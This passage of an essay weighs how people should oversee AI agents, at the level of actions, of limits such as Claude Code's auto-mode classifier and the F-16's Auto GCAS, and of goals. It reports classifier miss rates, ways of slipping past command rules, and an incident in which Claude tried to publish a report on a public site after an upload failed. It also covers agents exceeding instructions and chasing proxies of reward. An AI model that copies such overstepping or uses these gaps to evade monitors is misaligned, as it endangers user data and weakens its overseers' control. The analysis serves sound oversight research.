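Users and administrators can describe, in ordinary language, which code repositories, cloud storage and internet domains the classifier should trust, and can add denials and exceptions. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for a whole organisation or impose a deny rule that the software enforces before the classifier runs and that no developer can override. A developer's personal exception can cancel an organisation's softer denials. Users can also set a limit in conversation, for example by writing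 "don't push". The classifier enforces the limit until the user lifts it, but the limit can be lost if the software drops that message when it shortens a long conversation.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user for approval again. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Nobody can change these thresholds. If an automated run has no user to prompt, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues with the rest of the task.

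In auto mode, a classifier takes over checking individual actions, and the person sets limits instead. This weakens part of the argument for limits, because the classifier has to interpret rules written in prose. A cap of 10,000 euros applies the same way every time, but reading a prose rule doesn't tell people how the classifier will apply it.

When Anthropic tested the original version on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its staff, the full process blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions, though 52 cases are too few for a precise rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic considered these results a clear gain for people who would otherwise switch off all checks,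 and arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully. This leaves open how many people do review carefully. In a later test with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the people did.

When auto mode launched, the programmer Simon Willison objected to the idea of an AI check. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wanted agents to run in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections in a fixed, predictable way. In August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but still preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic answers that a sandbox needs new settings for each new capability, and that any task requiring network access breaks the isolation. The two methods can be combined,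 with a sandbox blocking everything an agent doesn't need and the AI check covering the dangerous things it does need.

### When a person acts and the machine enforces the limit

Aviation has long used the reverse arrangement. On Airbus airliners since the A320, which entered service in 1988, flight computers normally stop the pilots from stalling the aircraft, banking it too steeply or overstressing its structure. With this flight-envelope protection, a pilot who has to avoid a mountain can pull the control stick all the way back, and the computers hold the wing just short of a stall. The protection depends on accurate measurements. When ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, the stall protection stopped working along with the autopilot.

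The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, enforces a limit in the F-16 fighter when the pilot cannot. Hard turns can make a pilot black out, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) cites research that put the total period of incapacity at 28 seconds. A warning is useless during that time. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

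Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began its recovery manoeuvre now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes within a safety margin of the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity until the ground is no longer a threat. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time, according to the U.S. Air Force.

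The prediction is necessary because a vehicle can be within a limit and already certain to break it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at a hundred miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. If a car can slow down at a rate *a* and the wall is a distance *d* away, its highest safe speed is √(2*ad*). For a car that can slow down at 8 metres per second squared and a wall 25 metres away, this is 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. The limiter has to act before the car exceeds that speed. Digital limits can have the same problem. The retailer can use its ninety-day archive to reverse a wrong deletion only if someone notices the mistake before day ninety.

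Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organizations helped develop the system, so neither count is independent. But the designers set the system to wait until after an alert pilot would have pulled up, so few of these pilots would probably have recovered without it. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system this spring, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

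The collision system works without anyone having to understand the pilot. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) treats the human pilot as a "black box" and the collision system as a "white box" that engineers can inspect. The same limiter could therefore supervise an AI pilot. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) designed a limiter for both human and AI pilots. Their system mixes the pilot's commands with those of a safe backup manoeuvre. The backup's weight ranges from 0, when the pilot has full control, to 1, when the backup does. It rises as the aircraft approaches a limit and falls as it turns away, so the pilot usually keeps some control.

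In September 2024 a human pilot tested the system on a modified F-16 and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. The aircraft completed all 14 tests and stayed within the altitude and airspace limits, but it exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g. This happened because the researchers had limited the command rather than the force itself, and had used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds. The limit was slightly less exact in practice than as written, even in a field where engineers can measure everything that matters.

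### Where limits fail

Someone has to think of a limit before it can stop anything. Nobody had told the drone in the village to avoid funeral processions. Anthropic's list of blocked actions has also grown since launch to include, for example, links that carry private data in the web address. Supporters of limits reply that a good one describes the outcome to avoid, so its designers need not foresee every route to it. Auto GCAS works whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or disoriented, and an agent whose account can open only two databases can't directly change a third, whatever it attempts. This reply is strong where software can measure the outcome, as it can with altitude or access, but weak for something like disrespect to mourners. In that case, the designers have to rely on the drone to recognise that the situation is unusual and refer it to a person.

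An action can also comply with a rule but defeat its purpose, as the twenty payments of 9,900 euros do, even without any intent to cheat. A Claude Code user can require a prompt before every command that begins with "git push", which uploads code, but the rule doesn't cover the same command with an extra option between "git" and "push". In one incident at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

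Auto mode blocked that attempt because Anthropic instructs the classifier to assess what an action would do. If an agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to assess the program. But judging effects brings back the errors of interpretation that a fixed rule avoids. Anthropic recommends fixed deny rules for actions that must never run. That seems right for the worst outcomes, provided someone tests the rule against other ways of writing the same command.

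The objection with the most data behind it is that people loosen limits that annoy them. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule to let shell commands run without a prompt. It reported that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A typical broad rule lets the agent run any Python program, which can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the protection. If they are shares of only those who wrote a rule, about 24% of active users did. The share of active users with their own rule was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

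Anthropic published these figures to argue for auto mode. They are also evidence against approving each action, since the users were trying to avoid approval prompts. But they cast doubt on the idea that people set limits once, with time to think. Many of these users probably wrote their rules in the middle of a task to make a prompt go away.

One remedy is to make limits less annoying. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. In a psychological study of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to decide that the system should act only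 when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late. They also gave pilots an off switch, which increased pilots' trust in the system. Acting so late leaves little room for error, but the designers accepted a smaller safety margin so that pilots would keep the system on.

The other remedy is to take the decision away from the person who is annoyed. Auto mode suspends the broadest personal allow-rules while it runs, and an administrator's deny rule stays in force even when it frustrates a developer. The people who set the limits can still loosen them. At launch, auto mode blocked agents from uploading code directly to a project's main branch, because this bypassed review by colleagues. Anthropic now allows it by default, though the classifier still checks the content. The change may be a sensible correction to a rule that blocked too much harmless work, or it may be the same erosion,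 carried out by someone else. To tell which, a company would need a record of what the old limit had stopped.

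## The case for a person who chooses goals and plans

Nobody can tell whether a limit is too strict without knowing what the work is for. In the retailer's clean-up, the aim could be to save storage space or to protect the privacy of people who no longer shop there, and each aim calls for different deletions. A better agent can estimate what each would cost and how many records it would remove. It cannot learn from the database which aim matters more, because that depends on what the retailer's managers value and which of them has the right to decide. The case for the policy level rests mainly on this point, because a machine doesn't gain the right to choose a task by getting better at it, even though there is then less reason to check each of its actions.

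There are also few such choices. The employee who approved deletions faced forty-two requests, while the plan fits on one page, so the retailer can have a lawyer, a database engineer and a manager spend an afternoon on it. People who know what the company needs can take part even if they can't read a database command. Anthropic found some support for this in seven months of coding sessions with its agent. People in every major occupation achieved what they set out to do nearly as often as software engineers did. Success rose with knowledge of the subject, though experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge.

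*An Introduction to Agent Engineering* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a study of about 400,000 sessions in which people made about 70% of the planning decisions and the AI made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This suggests that many users already work at the policy level, though no rule requires it. But the AI made the other 30% of the planning decisions, and the study counted a session as a success if users got what they wanted, regardless of whether their goal was a good one.

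Miller points out that delegation between people has worked repeatedly throughout history, particularly in war, but also that a badly trained subordinate can cause more work than delegation saves. A good human subordinate brings years of shared training, so a few words from the leader are enough. Miller's playbook was an attempt to give a machine some of that shared knowledge.

### How the playbook works

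Miller's group built one version of the playbook with Honeywell Laboratories, for a leader who plans missions for several unmanned combat aircraft. A coach's players already know the play. The software's equivalent of that knowledge is a shared task model, a description of each kind of mission that both the operator's screen and the automatic planner use. Planning a mission goes like this:

1. The operator picks a mission type. The prototype offered three: interdiction, suppression of enemy air defences, and airfield denial, which means stopping an enemy from using an airfield.
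2. For airfield denial, the operator marks four places on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Every acceptable plan has to include them. The operator can also choose the aircraft or leave that to the planner.
3. The operator presses "Finish Plan" to hand over the rest, or fills in more steps first. The task model already specifies that the aircraft must fly in, attack and fly out. An operator who cares how they fly in can open that part of the plan, choose between a formation and dispersed flight, and continue down to manoeuvres that the aircraft's control software can carry out alone.
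4. The planner completes the plan or reports that it cannot, for example because the target is too far away for the aircraft's fuel.

A workable plan for several aircraft could take as few as five selections, which matches the count of one mission type plus its four places. In flight, another component makes momentary adjustments. For a later version that would direct aircraft already in the air, Miller wanted the planner to keep monitoring and to report when headwinds, broken equipment or enemy action made the plan unlikely to succeed.

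Reporting the failure protects the operator's authority as much as the menus do. A planner that replaced the distant target with a nearer one without telling the operator would have produced a feasible plan, but made a decision that belonged to the operator. If it reports the fuel problem instead, the operator can choose another target, move the staging point or cancel the mission.

The prototype gave operators less control than the policy level is meant to give. An operator could order an airfield-denial mission but could not give the planner the bare goal of destroying an airfield, and could not forbid it to use a certain valley or type of munition. Miller expected that fairly small software changes would allow both. Operators also could not define a new type of mission, so they could choose only from the types that engineers had foreseen.

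### Scoring outcomes by stated priorities

Miller's policy statements are for supervisors who have no single goal in mind or must give instructions long before they know the circumstances. Each statement is a rule that attaches a value to a kind of situation. For each option, the software checks which rules apply to the expected result and collects their values so that it can compare the options. In the battlefield network, where commanders rated requests for information, Miller's group also explored partial credit for reports that arrived late or at low resolution.

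Several people may have a say in the same decision. In one of Miller's examples, a unit's commander gives a request an importance of 0.9, but the next commander up gives it 0.5 and has chosen to replace the subordinate's figure. The third commander, one level higher, gives it 0.7 and has chosen to average that with the figure from below, so the final importance is (0.5 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.6.

The group applied the same idea to airline dispatchers, who have to balance the interests of passengers, crew schedulers, maintenance, marketing and finance. Suppose a storm forces an airline either to delay a flight by four hours or to cancel it. With invented scores, the comparison could look like this:

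| | Delay | Cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Score for passengers' interests | −3 | −8 |
| Score for finance | −6 | −2 |
| Total with equal weights | −4.5 | −5.0 |
| Total with 70% of the weight on finance | −5.1 | −3.8 |

The airline should delay the flight if the weights are equal, but cancel it if finance gets more weight. Even if a machine predicted the storm and its costs perfectly, someone would still have to set the weights.

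The person who sets them has to express values as numbers in advance, without knowing that the storm will come on Christmas Eve. Miller thinks more specific instructions usually bring a commander closer to the desired result, and would keep abstract priorities mainly for situations nobody expected.

### Trials with simulated robots

When Miller described these systems, they were proofs of concept, and the group had not yet rigorously tested whether they improved performance. The main evidence comes from a game of capture the flag. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments and a computational analysis in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots against an opponent with the same number. Participants directed their robots with automated plays, by setting waypoints by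 hand, or with both methods.

As the paper's title states, the flexible interface improved performance. *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) lists other benefits that flexible delegation can bring, including better situation awareness, a more balanced workload and more accurate use of the automation.

This is weaker support for the policy level than it seems. Participants with both methods could call a play and still steer a single robot by hand, so the result supports being able to change levels at least as much as it supports staying at the top one. The rules also fixed the goal. Participants chose how to capture the flag but never had to decide whether it was worth capturing, which is the kind of decision the argument from values is about.

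### The authority to change a goal

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most developed recent version of the argument from authority. It defines the principal as the person or institution with the right to set or revise a system's goal. A machine can help clarify what the principal already wants, because that is a matter of information, but setting or revising the goal requires authority that only an institution's rules can confer. Suppose a retailer tells an agent to delete old records. The agent is clarifying the goal if it asks whether "old" means seven years or ten, but it has changed the goal if it decides to keep the records for a marketing campaign, even if the campaign is a good idea. Li and colleagues would have AI analyse and advise while the principal decides on matters such as research agendas, product definitions and the aims of public policy.

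They add a mathematical argument. Suppose two runs of a system leave the same internal record, but the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them. Software that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them, and adding more monitors that read the same record cannot help. For example, a bibliography entry can look the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so someone or something has to search the literature to check.

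That argument shows a need for outside information, but not for a person. Software can search the literature, and Li and colleagues accept that data, sensors and automatic verifiers can carry out checks. Their case for people therefore depends on who has authority over the AI's purposes. They consider only AI systems that serve human purposes, so people have the final say on those purposes almost by definition.

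The distinction still matters in practice, as their formula for spacing routine checks shows. If each step of a task is correct with a probability of at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were correct, then *L* steps in a row are all correct with a probability of at least *p*ᴸ. To keep that figure at or above a target *τ*, a designer can leave at most ln *τ* / ln *p* steps between checks, rounded down. With a target of 50%, this allows 13 steps when *p* is 95% and 68 when *p* is 99%. A more reliable machine therefore needs fewer checks, but it does not gain the right to revise the goal, however high *p* is.

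Courts may make the same distinction. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that they could claim a discounted fare after the trip, contrary to the airline's rules. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A company that is responsible for its system's promises has good reason to settle who may decide them.

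### What managing agents involves

The best data on people who have moved towards the policy level come from a company that makes the agents. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the agents in employees' interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues call managing agents "meta-work". It rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*. The rise took about half a year, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, and over the same period the number of guides that employees wrote for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500.

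According to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, an automatic classifier sorted through one-line summaries of a sample of 2,000 chats. It counted those about writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning or reviewing for other agents, monitoring groups of agents, or documenting ways of working. The 22% is therefore a share of chats, not working hours, and it combines choosing plans with checking output and building dashboards. Still, in an April survey, a fifth of employees' answers to an open question described a shift from doing the work to managing Claudes (Token Runner, *The Missing Junior*, 2026).

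These figures fit the claim that people move up the hierarchy as agents improve, but they fit poorly with the claim that there are few decisions to make at the top, because agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. The waiting may not matter much, since an idle agent is not necessarily a loss. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business.

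Hochstein also cites an engineer's complaint that agents raise trivial requests and emergencies with the same urgency. In response, some employees have one agent sort the others' requests. This saves attention, but it also lets that agent influence which decisions reach a person. Other companies may not see the same pattern, because Anthropic has rebuilt its work around its own product and tripled in size within a year.

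### Goals that leave too much out

The goal "Remove old records" doesn't mention the lawsuit or the company the retailer bought, and it doesn't define "old". Critics of the policy level expect most goals to be similarly incomplete. The playbook reduced this problem by requiring the user to specify four places before it made a plan, but its engineers knew in advance which facts an airfield mission needs. Nobody has listed the facts needed for everything people ask of a general-purpose agent, so the agent itself has to detect when something is missing.

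Anthropic considers this an important safety mechanism, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The company wants to train models to recognise their own uncertainty and ask for confirmation, alongside permissions and human approval. That should help with a vague word like "old", but less with the false dates, which an agent may never doubt.

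A machine can also pursue something other than the goal it was given. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which trained agents could still navigate when their surroundings changed, but headed for things that had merely accompanied the reward in training. Clearer instructions don't fix this. Someone has to compare the results with the goal, so a person who sets policy still depends on checks at lower levels. Supporters can accept this, since they don't argue that people should only choose goals.

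### When the machine writes the menu

In Miller's playbook, the planner chose which optional steps to show the operator, taking them from a library of plays and leaving out those that were not feasible at that moment. If the planner had the wrong fuel figure for an aircraft, it could leave out a good option, and an operator who never saw that option would have no reason to ask about it.

In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that this is already happening in military intelligence and surveillance. They write that before any human review begins, the options selected by AI have already narrowed what people believe they can do. They give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

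A missing option is even harder to notice when an AI agent drafts plans in prose. The agent might offer the retailer three ways of deleting records when the cheapest solution is to buy more storage and delete nothing. A manager can guard against this by writing down the aim and one possible approach before reading the agent's proposals. The software can also list the options it rejected and why, much as the playbook's planner reported an impossible mission. Both remedies take time, which is easier to find for one plan than for forty-two approvals. They also require a manager who still knows the work well enough to notice when an option is missing.

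### Authority in name only

People can keep the right to decide but lose their influence over what happens. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make this argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if people keep all their formal rights.

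The same could happen in a company. The board relies on AI forecasts when it approves a strategy that AI drafted, while it loses customers to competitors that accept such strategies faster. Every approval is voluntary, but a board that wants to refuse may no longer have staff who could write an alternative.

Anthropic's figures suggest how this might begin. Hochstein reports that at 250 words a minute, an employee in marketing would need 12 hours to read a week of their agents' output. In finance it would take 43 hours, and in engineering and research 424, more than the 168 hours in a week. Much of that output is intermediate work that nobody needs to read. But people who can't read it all have to rely on a selection or summary, which an agent may also have made.

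The argument from authority does not fully answer this, because it establishes who should decide, not who actually decides. Li and colleagues recognise this gap. They set conditions for a sign-off that resemble those for meaningful oversight, and they leave open whether an authorised change of goal still takes effect once a system is running.

A company can test that. The retailer could change the aim from storage to privacy halfway through a trial run and see whether the deletions change. It could also add a few bad plans to the agent's proposals and count how many the managers reject, since a manager might approve everything because the plans are excellent or because the manager's authority is only nominal. Such tests are much less useful against the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because no one can run a trial on a whole economy, and competition penalises those who slow down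 to check.

### Judgement away from the point of action

Annett and Giordano are most concerned about where decisions happen. They describe five levels of autonomy, from software that merely assists a commander to systems that direct themselves in complex environments. As autonomy rises, human judgement moves from the moment of action to design, policy and advance authorisation. They argue that this shift removes both deliberation at the point of action and the delays that once forced commanders to pause. They see the danger in weak human engagement, not in autonomy itself.

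Someone who sets the rules for a mission the day before has time to deliberate, unlike Ramos, who was deciding in the middle of a firefight. But that person can't foresee every situation, such as a funeral procession. Annett and Giordano don't reject the policy level outright, since their definition of meaningful involvement includes authority over the design. They would also require human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold, understandable outputs, and auditable logs.

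They would also adjust the machine's freedom to the mission, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. An incoming missile poses a high risk and leaves only seconds to respond, and their proposal doesn't settle which rule should apply in that case.

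## The case for placing people at several levels or moving them between levels

In the retailer's clean-up, people were most likely to bring up the lawsuit while choosing the plan, checking a sample of the records would have revealed the false dates, and a daily cap limited the damage from mistakes nobody had foreseen. A company that places people at only one of these levels loses the protection of the other two.

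Some people think that different people should work at different levels at the same time, while others want the same person to move between levels as the work changes. The first approach can mostly be set up through job descriptions, but the second requires software that can take on more or less of the task.

### Layers of oversight in air traffic control

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer correct or stop individual outputs before they do harm. People in the systemic layer study results over days or weeks, then retrain or redesign the system. People in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts.

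One of their examples is air traffic control, where AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warn of collisions and recommend new flight paths. Each controller looks after one sector of airspace and can accept a recommendation, change it, ignore it or check it with the pilot. Supervisors watch the load across many sectors and can merge two quiet ones or split a busy one. Controllers and supervisors can both switch off a faulty tool. Engineers and developers study which recommendations the controllers rejected, along with the wind estimates and route calculations that produced them. Compliance staff can demand evidence and suspend a system.

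The three placements describe only part of this arrangement. A controller works at the action level, and a supervisor who decides when controllers may use a tool sets a limit. But a developer who retrains the prediction model changes the machine itself.

The layers are useful because some errors can't be seen in a single case. In another of Gaube and colleagues' examples, an employer's software transcribes and scores applicants' video interviews, but it transcribes some accents less accurately. A recruiter who notices a garbled transcript can ignore that applicant's score. But someone has to compare many applicants to find out whether a whole group is scoring too low. Gaube and colleagues worked through four such cases to see whether their framework was practical, but did not measure whether layered oversight catches more errors.

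### Different work at each level

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that people at different levels should also make different kinds of judgement. He gives the example of a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, though most white vans are harmless. An army will kill more civilians if it attacks on weak evidence and miss more real threats if it waits for strong evidence. No system can remove both risks, so someone has to decide how to balance them.

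Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 white vans pass through the area and ten carry explosives. On a sensitive setting, the targeting system flags nine of the ten, plus fifty harmless vans. On a stricter setting, it flags seven, plus five harmless vans. The sensitive setting stops two more bombs but puts forty-five more harmless vans at risk of attack. A soldier looking at one van cannot see this trade-off, and soldiers who each weigh the risks for themselves will treat similar vans differently.

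Santoro wants designers and commanders to settle the balance in advance, following military doctrine, the rules of engagement and the law. Operators in the field would then stop second-guessing individual targets and watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in the pattern of attacks. Santoro answers the objection that combat is too varied for this by arguing that a person under extreme time pressure is also likely to fail in a situation too novel for a well-trained model.

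That reply works best when the operator knows nothing the system doesn't, a condition Santoro includes. It is weaker when the operator can see something the designers left out, as with the funeral procession in the drone example. It is also weaker when a fault is new. If a faulty update makes the system treat every white van as hostile, an operator watching for patterns may recognise the fault only after several wrongful attacks, whereas someone who approves each attack has a chance to stop the first. Santoro makes a good case for setting the trade-off in advance, but a weaker one for giving up checks on single targets.

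### Adaptive and adaptable automation

A good arrangement may suit only part of a job. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* reports that, in a driving simulator, making the car respond more strongly to the wheel worsened lane-keeping on straight roads but improved it in curves, so no fixed setting was best for the whole route.

In adaptive automation, the software changes how much of the work the machine does. In adaptable automation, the person changes it. Adaptive software can switch in either direction: as *Adaptive automation*, a paper on distracted driving, explains, it can hand work back to an inattentive person or take work from an overloaded one. It needs a trigger, and researchers have tried several:

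- **Events.** An aircraft's defences might switch on when an attack begins. This works only for events that engineers foresaw, and it ignores how well the person is coping.
- **Performance.** The software counts the person's mistakes and takes over part of the work when there are too many.
- **Physiology.** Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, estimated the workload of 12 trainee air traffic controllers from their brain activity. When it was high, the software hid irrelevant aircraft and less urgent alerts. The trainees reacted faster with this help, but their own ratings of workload did not fall significantly.

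### Testing the two kinds of switching

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested automation that switches on when a person performs poorly. Sixteen young adults each ran twelve five-minute reconnaissance missions with a simulated drone and a ground robot. They had to identify targets, guide the robot past obstacles, answer radio messages and notice when icons moved on a map. In a third of the missions, they had no automation. In another third, software took over target identification halfway through. In the rest, the software took over at that point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon changes so far.

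| | No automation | Always switched on halfway | Switched on only after poor performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Participants' workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The adaptive version looks clearly better, but the reason is unclear. Nearly everyone performed badly enough to trigger the software, so it switched on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the fixed version. Participants therefore had almost the same help in both versions. The gap of 15 percentage points can hardly come from sparing capable people help they don't need, and the statistical results were the same without the participants who had not triggered the software.

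Any change in automation might make people more alert, whatever triggers it. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) compared a group whose automation changed based on their performance with a group whose automation changed on a timer, and found no significant difference in performance. With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but its result does not support the idea that automation has to change in response to performance.

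In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive and adaptable systems. Task performance improved by about 0.35 standard deviations, and workload fell by about 0.5. Some of the comparisons were with people who had no automation, so part of the benefit may come from having automation rather than adjusting it. Adjusting automation in response to a person's performance had the smallest and least consistent effects, and Johnson suggests people may worry that the machine will take over whenever they falter.

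*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an experiment in which the same people supervised several simulated drones under two arrangements. In some trials, software adjusted the automation of an image-analysis task according to performance. In others, participants could adjust it themselves at any time, an arrangement known as adaptable automation. When participants had control, they were slightly better at noticing changes in a separate task but slightly slower at analysing images. Ruff and Calhoun give no figures for either difference. They suggest that making the choice keeps people alert but takes time.

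Personality strongly predicted what participants chose. Highly extraverted people tended to choose the veto form of management by exception, while less extraverted people chose management by consent. This is a problem for adaptable automation, because the right amount of checking depends on the task rather than the operator's temperament.

In all of these drone experiments, work passed between a person and a machine, but nobody moved from approving actions to choosing goals, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about moving people between the three placements.

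### How Claude Code users change their supervision

People generally prefer to control the switching between levels themselves, according to research cited in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users were more likely to avoid approval prompts by choosing to approve every action automatically. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did this in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. The study was published in February, before Claude Code had auto mode.

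Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check actions beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. If so, many users move from management by consent to management by exception as they gain experience.

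The agent also moves people between levels. When Claude stopped by itself, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches, which is often a policy-level decision, and 11% of the time to get approval or confirmation before acting. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Other factors could explain the change in supervision. Anthropic notes that the default settings steered new users towards approving each action, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The figures also cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other people from the start.

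The study provides little evidence about safety because it did not count the harmful actions that users missed. Not every interruption was a caught error, either. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupted to supply context or corrections in roughly 3% of turns, and nobody knows how many turns needed them. The averages also don't show whether the interruptions came in the sessions with automatic approval. An interruption can also come too late, for example after the agent has deleted a file.

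Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The data suggest that many experienced users would dislike such a rule, but not that these users are equally safe without it. Software is also easier to test than legal or medical work, so the same habits could be riskier in those fields.

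Another figure in the study supports placing people at more than one level. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Any of those actions, about 8,000 in all, could be serious, but they are spread over thousands of customers, so people could realistically approve each one and leave the rest to limits and later checks.

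### Handovers and confusion about who is in charge

Moving a person between levels creates more handovers, and each one can go wrong. *What to Automate* (2013) warns that changing the level of automation may temporarily lower the operator's performance, which could cancel the benefit if the software switches levels often.

A person may also lose track of what the machine is doing. In Ruff and Calhoun's simulations, participants assigned tasks to drones and then planned new routes for them. They worked faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other mostly manual. A follow-up with a heavier workload found signs of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. These errors are a problem even if the levels never change during a job. An employee who must approve deletions but not edits could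 wrongly assume that the agent will also ask before overwriting a file.

Another weakness of performance triggers is that they rarely hand work back to people, because people tend to do well with a lot of help. Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment in which researchers set the software to lower the level of automation more readily than raise it. Participants then spent more time at lower levels and still analysed images faster and more accurately than with a fixed level.

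Supporters of adaptive automation recommend that software show each change, give the reason and let the person reverse it at once. Johnson found healthier patterns of trust in systems that did this. Adaptable automation avoids surprise switches, but it gives the person one more thing to manage. More choice doesn't always help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let operators of simulated uninhabited vehicles choose how much information the automation gave about its advice, but the operators used the advice no more accurately than with a fixed setting.

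A simpler remedy is to have few modes with obvious boundaries. The retailer could let its agent work freely on a copy of the database but require approval for every change to the live one. The employee would then need to know only which database the agent was using.

### Responsibility shared by several people

Placing different people at different levels avoids many of these handovers, but each person may assume that someone else is checking. Gaube and colleagues found this risk in their examples. In the hiring case, it was unclear how two official overseers divided responsibility. The same could happen between controllers and supervisors in air traffic control.

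A second reviewer can add less than expected. Two reviewers who each independently catch half of the errors catch 75% between them. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, barely more than one careful reviewer alone.

Santoro replies that everyone in the chain can be accountable, but for different things. Military justice already distinguishes between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and could apply the same distinctions to the people who design, buy and deploy AI systems. An engineer who ignored a known fault would then bear a different responsibility from one who followed established procedures in good faith.

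This helps assign blame when someone was at fault, but it helps less when everyone acted reasonably. In the retailer's clean-up, the manager might rely on the engineer's rule against deleting records marked for legal hold. The engineer might assume that the legal department had marked the relevant records, while the lawyers had never heard of the clean-up. Gaube and colleagues recommend exposing such gaps in advance by writing down what each overseer monitors, when that person must intervene and whom they must inform. The retailer could name one lawyer who has to confirm the legal-hold marks before the agent deletes anything.

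## Do people catch errors when they approve actions one by one?

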